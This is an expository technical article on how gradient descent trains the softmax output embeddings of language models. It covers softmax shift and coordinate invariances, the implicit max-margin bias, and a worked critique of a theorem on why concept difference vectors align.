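# What gradient descent does to output embeddings trained with a softmax loss

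## How a language model's output vectors are trained

Given some preceding text (the context), a language model assigns a probability of coming next to every token in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. Training uses gradient descent to adjust the model's parameters so that the tokens that did come next in a large body of text receive more probability. These parameters include one vector for each token in the model's last layer. In many trained models, the direction from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" is roughly the same as the direction from "king" to "queen". The training objective contains no term that rewards this pattern, and one explanation attributes it to gradient descent.

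### From a context to a probability

Whatever its architecture, the model condenses a context into a list of $d$ numbers, the context vector $h$. Each token $y$ has an output vector $w_y$ of the same length. For a sense of scale, the GPT-style models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, trained had between 768 and 2,560 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The score of a token, its logit, is the inner product of the two vectors:

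$$z_y = w_y \cdot h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{y,i}\, h_i .$$

A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the whole set of logits into probabilities:

$$q(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}} ,$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Every $q(y)$ is above zero, and together they add up to 1.

Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, called the table of output vectors the output embedding; much of the later literature calls it the "unembedding". Models also have an input embedding, a table with one vector per token that converts text into numbers at the start of the network. Some models use a single table for both, which is called weight tying. According to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, the Qwen3 family ties the tables in its models of up to 4 billion parameters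 and separates them in those of 8 billion or more, while OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 keep them separate at every size. An account of output vectors alone applies exactly to models with separate tables. It probably also applies in part to tied models, because the shared table becomes more like an output table than an input table. After the best linear alignment, Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between a tied OLMo table and the output table of an untied sister model, compared with 0.53 for the input table.

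### The loss, and which tokens can follow

Training needs a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For one context followed by token $t$, that number is $-\log q(t)$, which is zero when the model gave $t$ all the probability and grows without limit as $q(t)$ approaches zero. Over a whole corpus it helps to group identical contexts together, as Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, does. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of the training examples in which context $j$ occurs, and $p_j(y)$ the fraction of those occurrences in which token $y$ came next. The average loss, the cross-entropy, is then

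$$L = -\sum_j \pi_j \sum_y p_j(y)\, \log q_j(y) .$$

The $p_j(y)$ are the target probabilities and the $q_j(y)$ are the predicted probabilities. The loss is always at least the entropy of the data, $-\sum_j \pi_j \sum_y p_j(y) \log p_j(y)$, and would equal it only if the predictions matched the targets everywhere.

Most of the targets are zero. Thrampoulidis gives the context "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer" or "mother" may follow but "run" and "and" will not. The tokens with a target above zero form the support of the context:

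$$S_j = \{\, y : p_j(y) > 0 \,\} .$$

A softmax probability is never exactly zero, so if some token lies outside some support, training can move the loss toward its floor but cannot reach it with any finite set of output vectors.

In practice, the size of a context's support depends on the context's length. Thrampoulidis (2024) considered it "essentially improbable" that every context in a real corpus would have just one follower. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from the observation that long training contexts are overwhelmingly unique, so each unique context has a support of one token. The two statements are compatible because short contexts recur and long ones mostly do not. But the second means that a theory built on repeated contexts with several followers describes a good part of modern training only indirectly. This limitation is less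 serious because a context affects the output vectors only through its context vector $h$. If the network gives two contexts with different followers nearly the same context vector, they act on the output vectors almost as one context with two followers would.

### The gradient

Gradient descent repeats one operation: compute how the loss changes with each parameter, then move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the output vectors the calculation is short. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) carries it out in a form that covers targets spread over several tokens. Take a single context first. From the softmax formula, $\log q(y) = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, and since the targets sum to 1 the loss becomes

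$$L = -\sum_y p(y)\, z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u} .$$

Differentiating with respect to one logit $z_y$ gives $-p(y)$ from the first term and $e^{z_y}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is $q(y)$, from the second:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = q(y) - p(y) .$$

The logit is $w_y \cdot h$, so its derivative with respect to $w_y$ is simply $h$, and the chain rule yields $(q(y) - p(y))\,h$ for the output vector. Summing over contexts with their weights, and stepping against the gradient with step size $\eta$, gives the update

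$$w_y \;\leftarrow\; w_y + \eta \sum_j \pi_j\, \bigl(p_j(y) - q_j(y)\bigr)\, h_j .$$

Where the model underrates a token, the token's output vector moves towards that context vector; where the model overrates it, the vector moves away. (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk credit the single-context version to a 2021 paper by Biś and colleagues, though Press and Wolf had already printed it in 2016.)

By this formula, output vectors move only along context vectors, so each one is its random starting point plus a weighted sum of the $h_j$. Every output vector moves at every step, because $q_j(y)$ is never zero. In contrast, Press and Wolf pointed out that in recurrent networks with separate input and output tables, a prediction step changes only the input vector of the current word, so the input vectors of rare words hardly move. Measurements by Lopardo and colleagues on a current type of model, an untied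 OLMo with a billion parameters, agree at least in direction. After 20,000 training steps, the output vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors.

The formula describes plain gradient descent on the output vectors with the context vectors held fixed. In a real model, training also changes the context vectors, whose gradient is $\sum_y (q(y) - p(y))\,w_y$, and developers mostly use the Adam optimizer, which rescales each step. Most of the proofs start with the simpler case of fixed context vectors and plain gradient descent.

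### One step with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, all three have the same logit, and the first is the correct one. The softmax gives each a probability of 1/3. The targets are 1, 0 and 0, so the updates are

| Token | Target | Predicted | Change in output vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1/3 | $+\tfrac{2}{3}\,\eta h$ |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | $-\tfrac{1}{3}\,\eta h$ |
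| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | $-\tfrac{1}{3}\,\eta h$ |

The correct token's vector moves along $h$, and the other two each move half as far in the opposite direction, so the three changes sum to zero. If the step size $\eta$ satisfies $\eta \lVert h \rVert^2 = 1$, the logits shift by 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, and the probabilities become roughly 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The second step is smaller, about +0.42, −0.21 and −0.21 times $\eta h$. The steps keep shrinking but never stop, because the correct token's probability approaches 1 without reaching it.

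Now let the first two tokens each follow this context half of the time. The targets are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and from equal logits the updates are +1/6, +1/6 and −1/3 times $\eta h$. Both tokens in the support receive the same update, so the difference between their vectors, $w_1 - w_2$, does not change. The difference between a token in the support and the one outside it, $w_1 - w_3$, grows by $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta h$. In later steps, $w_1 - w_2$ stays fixed and $w_1 - w_3$ keeps growing without bound.

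### Concepts and difference vectors

Differences between output vectors are also what the model's predictions depend on. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the denominator, which leaves

$$\log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = (w_a - w_b) \cdot h .$$

If $a$ is "queen" and $b$ is "king", the vector $w_a - w_b$ settles how strongly each context favours one over the other.

Here, a concept is a property with two values, such as grammatical gender. Two tokens can differ in a concept while agreeing in everything else. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalized concepts using such pairs in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) built a model of text on these concepts in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their model, a token is defined entirely by its combination of yes-or-no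 concept values, and no two combinations share a token. "Man" and "woman" form a counterfactual pair for gender, and so do "king" and "queen", which are both also royal. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open. Real words can have several meanings ("queen" is also a chess piece and a bee), and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one assumption might not hold in actual language models.

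The difference vector of a pair is the output vector of one token minus that of its partner, always in the same order:

$$\Delta_{\text{common}} = w_{\text{woman}} - w_{\text{man}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{royal}} = w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}} .$$

To compare two of them, researchers mostly use cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\Delta, \Delta') = \frac{\Delta \cdot \Delta'}{\lVert \Delta \rVert\, \lVert \Delta' \rVert} ,$$

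which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Length drops out. In a space of several hundred dimensions two unrelated random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so even a cosine of 0.3 is well above what chance produces.

Jiang and colleagues say that the output vectors encode a concept linearly if the difference vectors of all pairs for that concept are positive multiples of one direction $u$. The cosine between any two of these differences is then exactly 1. This condition is weaker than the word analogy in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should be near "queen", because the analogy also requires the differences to agree in length. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the analogy to work by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013 on recurrent language models, and they warn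 against taking it as a general law. The regularity exists but is patchy. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the questions on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one with more varied relations.

### Implicit bias

Many sets of output vectors usually achieve the lowest loss, so the set that training reaches can depend on the optimization method. *All or None*, a 2024 paper on next-token predictors, characterizes models that assign identical probabilities to everything even though their vectors differ. Target probabilities of zero leave the vectors even less determined, as the example with a single correct token shows. The loss falls towards zero if $w_1 - w_2$ and $w_1 - w_3$ grow in any directions that make an angle of less than 90 degrees with $h$. The two differences could therefore settle in quite different directions, and the predictions on the training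 data would become just as good.

Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of $h$ to both differences and leaves their components perpendicular to $h$ at their random starting values. As the part along $h$ grows, the rest becomes negligible, and both differences end up pointing along $h$. This preference for some solutions among many that fit the data equally well is called the implicit bias of the training algorithm. Thrampoulidis explains the word "implicit" by contrast with regularization, where the designer deliberately writes a preference into the loss. Here the preference comes from the shape of the loss and the way the algorithm updates the vectors. The outcome is harder to see when many context vectors pull in different directions, but for simple classification problems mathematicians have shown that the direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the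 widest margin.

The claim that Jiang and colleagues make is about what this bias does to concepts. As gradient descent goes on, the difference vectors of all pairs for one concept turn towards a common direction. If $\Delta^{(t)}$ and $\Delta'^{(t)}$ are the difference vectors of any two such pairs after $t$ steps, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \cos\bigl(\Delta^{(t)}, \Delta'^{(t)}\bigr) = 1 .$$

The claim concerns the last layer, where inner products with $h$ produce the logits. Lee and colleagues reasonably object to using it as evidence about vectors in a network's middle layers, where the softmax formula does not apply.

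## What the softmax leaves undetermined

The softmax depends only on differences between logits. If the same number $k$ is added to every logit of a context, each exponential gains a factor $e^k$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_y+k}}{\sum_u e^{z_u+k}} = \frac{e^k\, e^{z_y}}{e^k \sum_u e^{z_u}} = q(y) .$$

The logits 2, 1, 0 and the logits 102, 101, 100 both give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, because the softmax is shift invariant, meaning that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves the converse in an appendix. Two sets of logits with the same probabilities can differ only by a constant added to every logit, since $\log q(a)/q(b) = z_a - z_b$ fixes the differences between logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use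 this to recover logits, up to a constant, from the log-probabilities that commercial services return. Subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary gives the logits minus their average.

For the output vectors, the equivalent step is to add one vector $c$ to all of them. Each logit becomes

$$(w_y + c)\cdot h = z_y + c \cdot h .$$

The extra term varies between contexts but is the same for every token within a context, so no prediction changes. Differences such as $w_{\text{woman}} - w_{\text{man}}$ do not change either. The predictions therefore do not determine where the output vectors as a whole sit relative to the origin.

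In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) shifted the output vectors of several released models and compared the predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. The divergences were about $10^{-9}$ or less. The invariance holds only in exact arithmetic, and coarse rounding breaks it. When they rounded the output vectors of Phi-4-mini to 4 bits, the divergence from the original model was 1.23. Subtracting four times the mean output vector before rounding reduced the divergence to 0.35.

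### The mean output vector under gradient descent

If moving all output vectors together leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient can have no component along that movement. The update formula confirms it. Summed over the vocabulary, the changes in one step are

$$\eta \sum_j \pi_j \Bigl(\sum_y p_j(y) - \sum_y q_j(y)\Bigr) h_j = \eta \sum_j \pi_j\,(1-1)\,h_j = 0 .$$

The mean output vector $\bar w = \frac{1}{V}\sum_y w_y$, where $V$ is the number of tokens, stays exactly at its randomly initialized value. This holds for any data and any context vectors, including when training uses random batches or changes the context vectors at the same time.

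*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form of this result. It adapts Noether's theorem, which derives conserved quantities from symmetries in physics, to show that a symmetry of the loss yields a quantity that training cannot change if the steps are infinitely small. For the softmax, the conserved quantities are the column sums of the last layer's weights, each of which is $V$ times the corresponding coordinate of the mean output vector. Other parts of a network have conservation laws that finite steps break. Batch normalization, for example, confines the weights feeding it to a sphere, and a straight step tangent to the sphere leaves it. The softmax law holds for steps of any size because it confines the output vectors to a flat set, which the steps never leave.

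The conserved value is also small. If the coordinates start as independent random numbers averaging zero, the mean of 50,000 vectors is roughly 220 times shorter than a typical vector, so plain gradient descent keeps the output vectors nearly centred on the origin. In trained language models, the output vectors are often centred far from the origin. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) attributes this to the Adam optimizer.

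### Where the invariance breaks

Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction $\lambda$ at each step. This breaks the shift invariance of the training procedure, though the predictions remain shift-invariant. Summing the updates gives $\bar w \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\bar w$, so the mean decays exponentially. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the value Stollenwerk and colleagues use, 100,000 steps of otherwise plain gradient descent would shrink it by a factor of about 22,000. Kunin and colleagues tested the corresponding prediction on the image classifier VGG-16, and the column sums of its last layer closely followed the predicted curves. When they added heavy momentum, the sums oscillated, as predicted.

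Weight decay favours the centred version because that version is the shortest. Kadav and colleagues show this for the output vectors left after subtracting $t$ times the mean:

$$\sum_y \lVert w_y - t\bar w \rVert^2 = \sum_y \lVert w_y - \bar w \rVert^2 + V(1-t)^2 \lVert \bar w \rVert^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $t = 1$.

Some developers add a penalty, the z-loss, to keep logits from growing too large. It equals $\lambda (\log Z)^2$, where $Z = \sum_u e^{z_u}$ is the denominator of the softmax. Adding $k$ to all logits raises $\log Z$ by $k$, so the penalty depends on the shift. It adds $2\lambda \log Z \; q(y)\,h$ to the gradient of each output vector. These terms sum to $2\lambda \log Z \; h$ over the vocabulary, so the penalty moves the mean output vector along the context vectors. Stollenwerk and colleagues list OLMo among the models trained with the z-loss.

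Weight tying also breaks the invariance, because shifting a shared table changes the network's input vectors and hence the context vectors. Each shared vector's gradient includes a second term from its use as an input, and these terms need not sum to zero over the vocabulary. To shift the output vectors of a tied model, Kadav and colleagues shift a separate copy of the table and leave the input table unchanged.

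In a model with soft-capped logits, adding the same vector to every output vector changes even the predicted probabilities. Gemma 2 replaces each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$ before the softmax, which keeps it between −30 and 30. Logits of 0 and 30 become 0 and 22.8. If both are first raised by 30, they become 22.8 and 28.9, and the gap between them falls from 22.8 to 6.1. Kadav and colleagues avoid this problem for Gemma 4 by adding the amount the shift removed back to the logits before the cap.

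### A change of coordinates

The second freedom involves the context vectors as well. Take any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $A$, multiply every output vector by $A$, and multiply every context vector by the inverse transpose $A^{-\top}$. The two matrices cancel in the inner product:

$$(A w_y)^{\top} (A^{-\top} h) = w_y^{\top} A^{\top} A^{-\top} h = w_y^{\top} h .$$

Every logit stays the same. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give both freedoms in one formula,

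$$w_y' = A w_y + c , \qquad h' = A^{-\top} h .$$

If the context vectors span all $d$ dimensions and the differences between output vectors do too, two models of equal dimension with identical predictions can differ only in these ways. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves this by adapting an earlier theorem. If the context vectors span fewer dimensions, the part of an output vector perpendicular to all of them can also be anything, because it never affects a logit.

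Real architectures restrict the matrix. According to Finlayson and colleagues, virtually all widely used language models normalize the context vector just before the output layer. The common RMS version rescales the vector to a fixed length and then typically multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The context vectors therefore lie on a sphere stretched along the coordinate axes, and a general matrix would tilt it into a shape the architecture cannot produce. The remaining freedom can still change the angles between output vectors. For instance, doubling the learned factor of one coordinate and halving that coordinate in every output vector changes no predictions. An analyst can remove this ambiguity by multiplying the learned factors into the output vectors. The context vectors then lie on an ordinary sphere, and if they cover it well enough, only rotations and reflections are left.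 These restrictions do not apply to a theoretical model without normalization.

### Which geometric statements survive

A two-dimensional example shows what each freedom does. Let the output vectors be

$$w_{\text{man}} = (1,0), \quad w_{\text{woman}} = (1,1), \quad w_{\text{king}} = (3,0), \quad w_{\text{queen}} = (3,2) .$$

The gender differences are $(0,1)$ and $(0,2)$, which are parallel. The royalty difference $w_{\text{king}} - w_{\text{man}} = (2,0)$ is perpendicular to both. "Man" and "king" have a cosine similarity of 1.

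Adding $c = (-2, 0)$ to all four vectors moves "man" to $(-1,0)$ and "king" to $(1,0)$. This changes their cosine from 1 to −1, but the model's predictions and all difference vectors stay the same. If the original vectors are instead multiplied by the matrix that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x+y,\, y)$, the gender differences become $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, which are still parallel, while the royalty difference stays at $(2,0)$. The angle between gender and royalty changes from 90 to 45 degrees.

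| Statement about the output vectors | Survives the shift | Survives the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two output vectors | no | no |
| Cosine between two difference vectors | yes | no |
| Two difference vectors are perpendicular | yes | no |
| Two difference vectors are exactly parallel | yes | yes |
| Ratio of lengths of two parallel difference vectors | yes | yes |

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, generalize from such cases that if a quantity changes under a change of parameters that leaves the model's function alone, it describes the parameters and not the model. By this standard, saying that two vectors are similar is a poor claim about a model, because similarity depends on an origin and on coordinates that the predictions do not fix. Saying that two concepts are orthogonal requires no origin but still depends on the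 coordinates. Some researchers choose the coordinates deliberately. For example, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the "causal inner product" of Park and colleagues, a choice of matrix and origin that puts output and context vectors into one space.

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, measured this freedom for older methods such as GloVe, whose training objective also depends only on products of two tables. Once rotations and uniform scaling are discounted, because they preserve cosines, the remaining invertible matrices form a family of $d(d+1)/2 - 1$ dimensions, or 295,295 for vectors of 768 numbers. The paper warns that one set of word vectors may beat another on similarity and analogy tests largely because of an arbitrary choice within this family.

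Parallelism escapes the problem because it can be restated without vectors. Suppose $w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}} = \beta\,(w_{\text{woman}} - w_{\text{man}})$ for some positive number $\beta$. Taking the inner product with $h$ gives, in every context,

$$\log \frac{q(\text{queen})}{q(\text{king})} = \beta \, \log \frac{q(\text{woman})}{q(\text{man})} .$$

Conversely, if this holds for every context, then $w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}} - \beta\,(w_{\text{woman}} - w_{\text{man}})$ is perpendicular to every context vector, so it must be zero if the context vectors span the space. Marconato and colleagues prove the equivalence in general. The equivalence makes exact parallelism a demanding condition. In a sentence about beehives, "queen" is much more likely than "king", but "woman" is not correspondingly more likely than "man", so a model that predicts such sentences well cannot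 have exactly parallel difference vectors for the two pairs.

Measured cosines therefore fall short of 1, and a cosine of, say, 0.9 has no protection. Some matrix takes any two vectors that are not parallel to any other two such vectors, so it could turn 0.9 into 0 or into 0.999. The claim that the cosine tends to 1 during training is safer. If $\theta$ is the angle between two difference vectors and $\theta'$ the angle after multiplication by $A$, then

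$$\sin\theta' \le \kappa \sin\theta ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which $A$ stretches any vector. For a fixed matrix, an angle that shrinks to zero still does so after the change of coordinates. Only the values along the way depend on the coordinates.

### What is left for the algorithm to choose

Even if predictions determine parallelism, gradient descent may still contribute to it, partly through its effect on the components of word vectors in directions that no context vector reaches. Marconato and colleagues point out that if these components were large and arbitrary, they would dominate the usual two-dimensional plots of word vectors, yet such plots do show parallel differences. They infer that the components are small in practice, and name the training algorithm as one possible reason. Plain gradient descent would keep small components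 small, since it leaves components perpendicular to fixed context vectors at their starting values.

Gradient descent also favors particular coordinates. A second model that starts at $w_y' = A w_y$ and $h' = A^{-\top} h$ makes the same predictions as the first. For a given error $p(y) - q(y)$, gradient descent moves the first model's output vector along $h$, which is the direction $A h$ in the second model's coordinates. But it moves the second model's output vector along $A^{-\top} h$. If the context vectors span the space, these two directions match for all of them only when $A^{\top}A$ is the identity, that is, when $A$ is a rotation or reflection. With any other $A$, gradient descent takes the two models to different places, even though they start with the same loss. A theorem that training makes different concepts perpendicular has to rely on this preference for particular coordinates.

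The softmax loss leaves the most undetermined where target probabilities are zero. In the model of text that Jiang and colleagues use, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" allows "king" and "queen" and excludes "man" and "woman". Parallel gender differences would require the ratio of $q(\text{woman})$ to $q(\text{man})$ in this context to match the ratio of $q(\text{queen})$ to $q(\text{king})$. The data fix the ratio for "queen" and "king", but for "woman" and "man" the loss only pushes both probabilities towards zero, which they can approach with any ratio between them. Whether the two gender differences are parallel therefore depends on the ratio that gradient descent produces.

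## Proof for one concept: why difference vectors align

Jiang and colleagues treat contexts that leave a concept open separately from contexts that settle it. If the model gives all pairs the same odds of female to male in each context that leaves gender open, the pairs' difference vectors agree exactly within the space spanned by those context vectors. Statistically independent concepts meet this condition, but Jiang and colleagues concede that it is stringent for language. The condition also doesn't cover contexts that settle gender. In their model of text, "king" has a target probability of zero after "She is a", so the log odds are infinite and the model cannot match them. Their Theorem 4 covers these contexts, and its proof depends on gradient descent.

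### The loss for one pair

Let gender take the value 1 for female and 0 for male. Theorem 4 uses two contexts that fix gender and leave every other concept open. "She is a" and "He is a" come close. Their context vectors, $h_1$ and $h_0$, stay fixed while the output vectors train. After "She is a", the probability of "king" should be zero relative to that of "queen", and after "He is a" the reverse should hold. With $\Delta = w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}}$, the two ratios are

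$$\frac{q_1(\text{king})}{q_1(\text{queen})} = e^{-\Delta\cdot h_1}, \qquad \frac{q_0(\text{queen})}{q_0(\text{king})} = e^{\Delta\cdot h_0} .$$

Theorem 4 takes as its loss the sum of these two ratios over all pairs that differ only in gender:

$$L = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \left( e^{-\Delta\cdot h_1} + e^{\Delta\cdot h_0} \right) .$$

With ten concepts there would be 512 such pairs. Each token belongs to only one of them, and no term of the loss mixes two pairs, so gradient descent on the whole sum does the same as gradient descent on each pair alone. One step is

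$$\Delta \;\leftarrow\; \Delta + \eta\left( e^{-\Delta\cdot h_1}\, h_1 - e^{\Delta\cdot h_0}\, h_0 \right) .$$

(Both output vectors of a pair move, in opposite directions, so their difference moves twice as far as either. The step size $\eta$ here includes that factor of two.)

According to the theorem, if $h_1 \neq h_0$ and the step size is appropriate, the cosine between the difference vectors of any two pairs tends to 1. Jiang and colleagues prove this in two sentences by splitting the loss into one problem per pair and citing a known result for the direction each difference vector ends up pointing in.

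Each pair's difference vector must have a positive inner product with $h_1$ and a negative one with $h_0$. The difference vectors align because this requirement is the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", and the pairs differ only in their random starting values. If all difference vectors started at zero, they would follow identical paths and the theorem would be trivial. The cited result is needed to show that they align even when they start at different values.

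### Why the direction settles

That result comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, who studied how a single vector $v$ learns to classify examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$. They fold the labels into the examples, so that $v$ classifies an example correctly when $v\cdot x_n$ is positive. With an exponential loss, gradient descent minimizes

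$$\sum_n e^{-v\cdot x_n} .$$

For a pair of tokens, $v$ is the difference vector and there are two examples, $h_1$ and $-h_0$. The result also covers the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-u})$, which is nearly equal to $e^{-u}$ when $u$ is large. The data must be separable, meaning some vector $v_*$ has a positive inner product with every example.

Separability implies that $v$ grows without bound. The inner product of $v_*$ with the downhill direction is

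$$\sum_n e^{-v\cdot x_n}\; v_*\cdot x_n ,$$

and every term of this sum is positive. The gradient is therefore never zero at any finite $v$. But gradient descent with small enough steps brings the gradient of a smooth loss arbitrarily close to zero. This is possible only if $v$ keeps growing and all the inner products $v\cdot x_n$ grow with it, so that the loss tends to zero.

The direction of growth depends on the examples that are hardest to classify. When $v = g\,u$ with direction $u$ and large $g$, an example contributes $e^{-g\, u\cdot x_n}\, x_n$ to the step. As $g$ increases, the examples with the smallest $u\cdot x_n$ contribute a growing share of the step. For example, if $h_1 = (1,0)$ and $h_0 = (-3,-1)$, the two examples are $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$. If the difference vector has reached $(5,0)$, their inner products with it are 5 and 15. The harder example then has a weight of $e^{-5}$,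 about 22,000 times the other's weight of $e^{-15}$. From then on, the difference vector grows almost entirely along $(1,0)$.

In the limit, the direction is a combination, with no negative weights, of the hardest examples alone. This property identifies it as the direction of

$$\hat v = \arg\min_v \lVert v\rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n ,$$

the shortest vector whose inner product with every example is at least 1. Equivalently, it is the max-margin direction, which separates the cases by the widest gap for a given length of vector. (The literature calls the hardest examples "support vectors", a name unrelated to the support of a context.) In the example above, the max-margin direction is $(1,0)$. If $h_1$ and $h_0$ have the same length, the two examples are equally hard and the max-margin direction is that of $h_1 - h_0$.

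Soudry and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps

$$v(t) = \hat v \,\log t + \rho(t) .$$

The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The $\log t$ growth of $v$ comes from the exponential loss. If $v = g\,\hat v$, the hardest examples have weight $e^{-g}$, so $g$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-g}$. The function $g = \log t$ has this property, because its rate of growth is $1/t = e^{-\log t}$. Any remaining effect of the random start is in $\rho(t)$, and it does not disappear but becomes small relative to $\hat v \log t$. The vector therefore keeps growing while its direction converges, which is called directional convergence.

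The direction also converges slowly. For almost all data sets, its error shrinks as $1/\log t$ and the gap between the cosine and 1 shrinks as $1/\log^2 t$, whereas the loss falls as $1/t$. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the training time. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained an image classifier. Between passes 50 and 4,000 through the data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the norm of the weights only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5.

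### A worked example

With two perpendicular context vectors it is possible to solve the equations exactly. Let $h_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $h_0 = (0,1,0)$, and replace the steps by gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, where time is the step size times the number of steps. If a difference vector has coordinates $(a, b, c)$, its loss is $e^{-a} + e^{b}$, and the coordinates obey

$$\frac{da}{dt} = e^{-a}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -e^{b}, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = 0 .$$

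From starting values $a_0$, $b_0$ and $c_0$, the solution is

$$a(t) = \ln\left(e^{a_0} + t\right), \qquad b(t) = -\ln\left(e^{-b_0} + t\right), \qquad c(t) = c_0 .$$

The first coordinate grows logarithmically, and the second does the same with the opposite sign. The third stays constant because neither context vector has a component along it. The max-margin direction is $(1,-1,0)$.

Suppose the difference vector of one pair starts at $(2,1,3)$ and that of another at $(-1,-2,-3)$, so that they point in nearly opposite directions.

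| Time | First pair | Second pair | Cosine | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 3) | (−1, −2, −3) | −0.93 | 2.85 |
| 10 | (2.86, −2.34, 3) | (2.34, −2.86, −3) | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 100 | (4.68, −4.61, 3) | (4.61, −4.68, −3) | 0.65 | 0.019 |
| $10^6$ | (13.8, −13.8, 3) | (13.8, −13.8, −3) | 0.95 | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{12}$ | (27.6, −27.6, 3) | (27.6, −27.6, −3) | 0.99 | $2\times10^{-12}$ |

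The cosine becomes positive at a time of about 5.5, and by time 100 the vectors have done most of their turning. Between times $10^6$ and $10^{12}$, the loss shrinks by a factor of a million, but the angle between the two vectors only falls from about 17 to 9 degrees. The cosine would not reach 0.999 until roughly time $10^{41}$.

The number of steps this takes depends on the step size, which cannot be arbitrarily large because the exponential loss is very steep for badly misclassified examples. Soudry and colleagues note that a step size below one divided by the initial loss is safe. Here that allows a step size of about 0.35, so a time of one million corresponds to at least 2.9 million steps.

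These long times are partly due to the large starting values. At late times, the gap between the cosine and 1 is approximately

$$1 - \cos(\Delta,\Delta') \approx \frac{(c_0 - c_0')^2}{4\,\ln^2 t} ,$$

where $c_0$ and $c_0'$ are the third coordinates of the two vectors. If all the starting values were a hundred times smaller, the initial cosine would still be −0.93, but by time 100 it would exceed 0.9999. How well two difference vectors align after a given amount of training therefore depends heavily on how large the random starting vectors are compared with what training adds. In a space of 768 dimensions, two context vectors would leave 766 perpendicular directions in which the difference vectors keep their starting values.

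### Context vectors that point the same way

Theorem 4 requires only that the two context vectors be different, which is too weak. Let $h_1 = (2,0)$ and $h_0 = (1,0)$. A difference vector $(a,b)$ would have to satisfy $2a > 0$ and $a < 0$, which is impossible. If these were the context vectors for "She is a" and "He is a", any output vectors that favoured "queen" over "king" after one would also favour it after the other, because $h_1$ is twice $h_0$.

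The data are then not separable, and the theorem of Soudry and colleagues does not apply. The loss for each pair is

$$e^{-2a} + e^{a} ,$$

which has a finite minimum of about 1.89 at $a = \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2 \approx 0.23$. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, extended the analysis to data of this kind. If every direction that improves the classification of one example worsens that of another, the loss has a unique minimum within the space the examples span, and gradient descent converges to it. The difference vectors do not grow, so their starting values continue to matter. Two of them that start with second coordinates of 3 and −3 end at $(0.23, 3)$ and $(0.23, -3)$, with a cosine of −0.99. The theorem as Jiang and colleagues state it is false in this case. The version that Jiang and colleagues published at the 2024 International Conference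 on Machine Learning has the same condition and the same proof.

The gap is easy to close. A separating direction exists whenever both context vectors are nonzero and neither is a positive multiple of the other. In that case

$$u = \frac{h_1}{\lVert h_1\rVert} - \frac{h_0}{\lVert h_0\rVert}$$

has a positive inner product with $h_1$ and a negative one with $h_0$, so the proof goes through. (If just one of the two is zero, its term in the loss is a constant, and the difference vectors still align along the other, with the sign that its context requires.)

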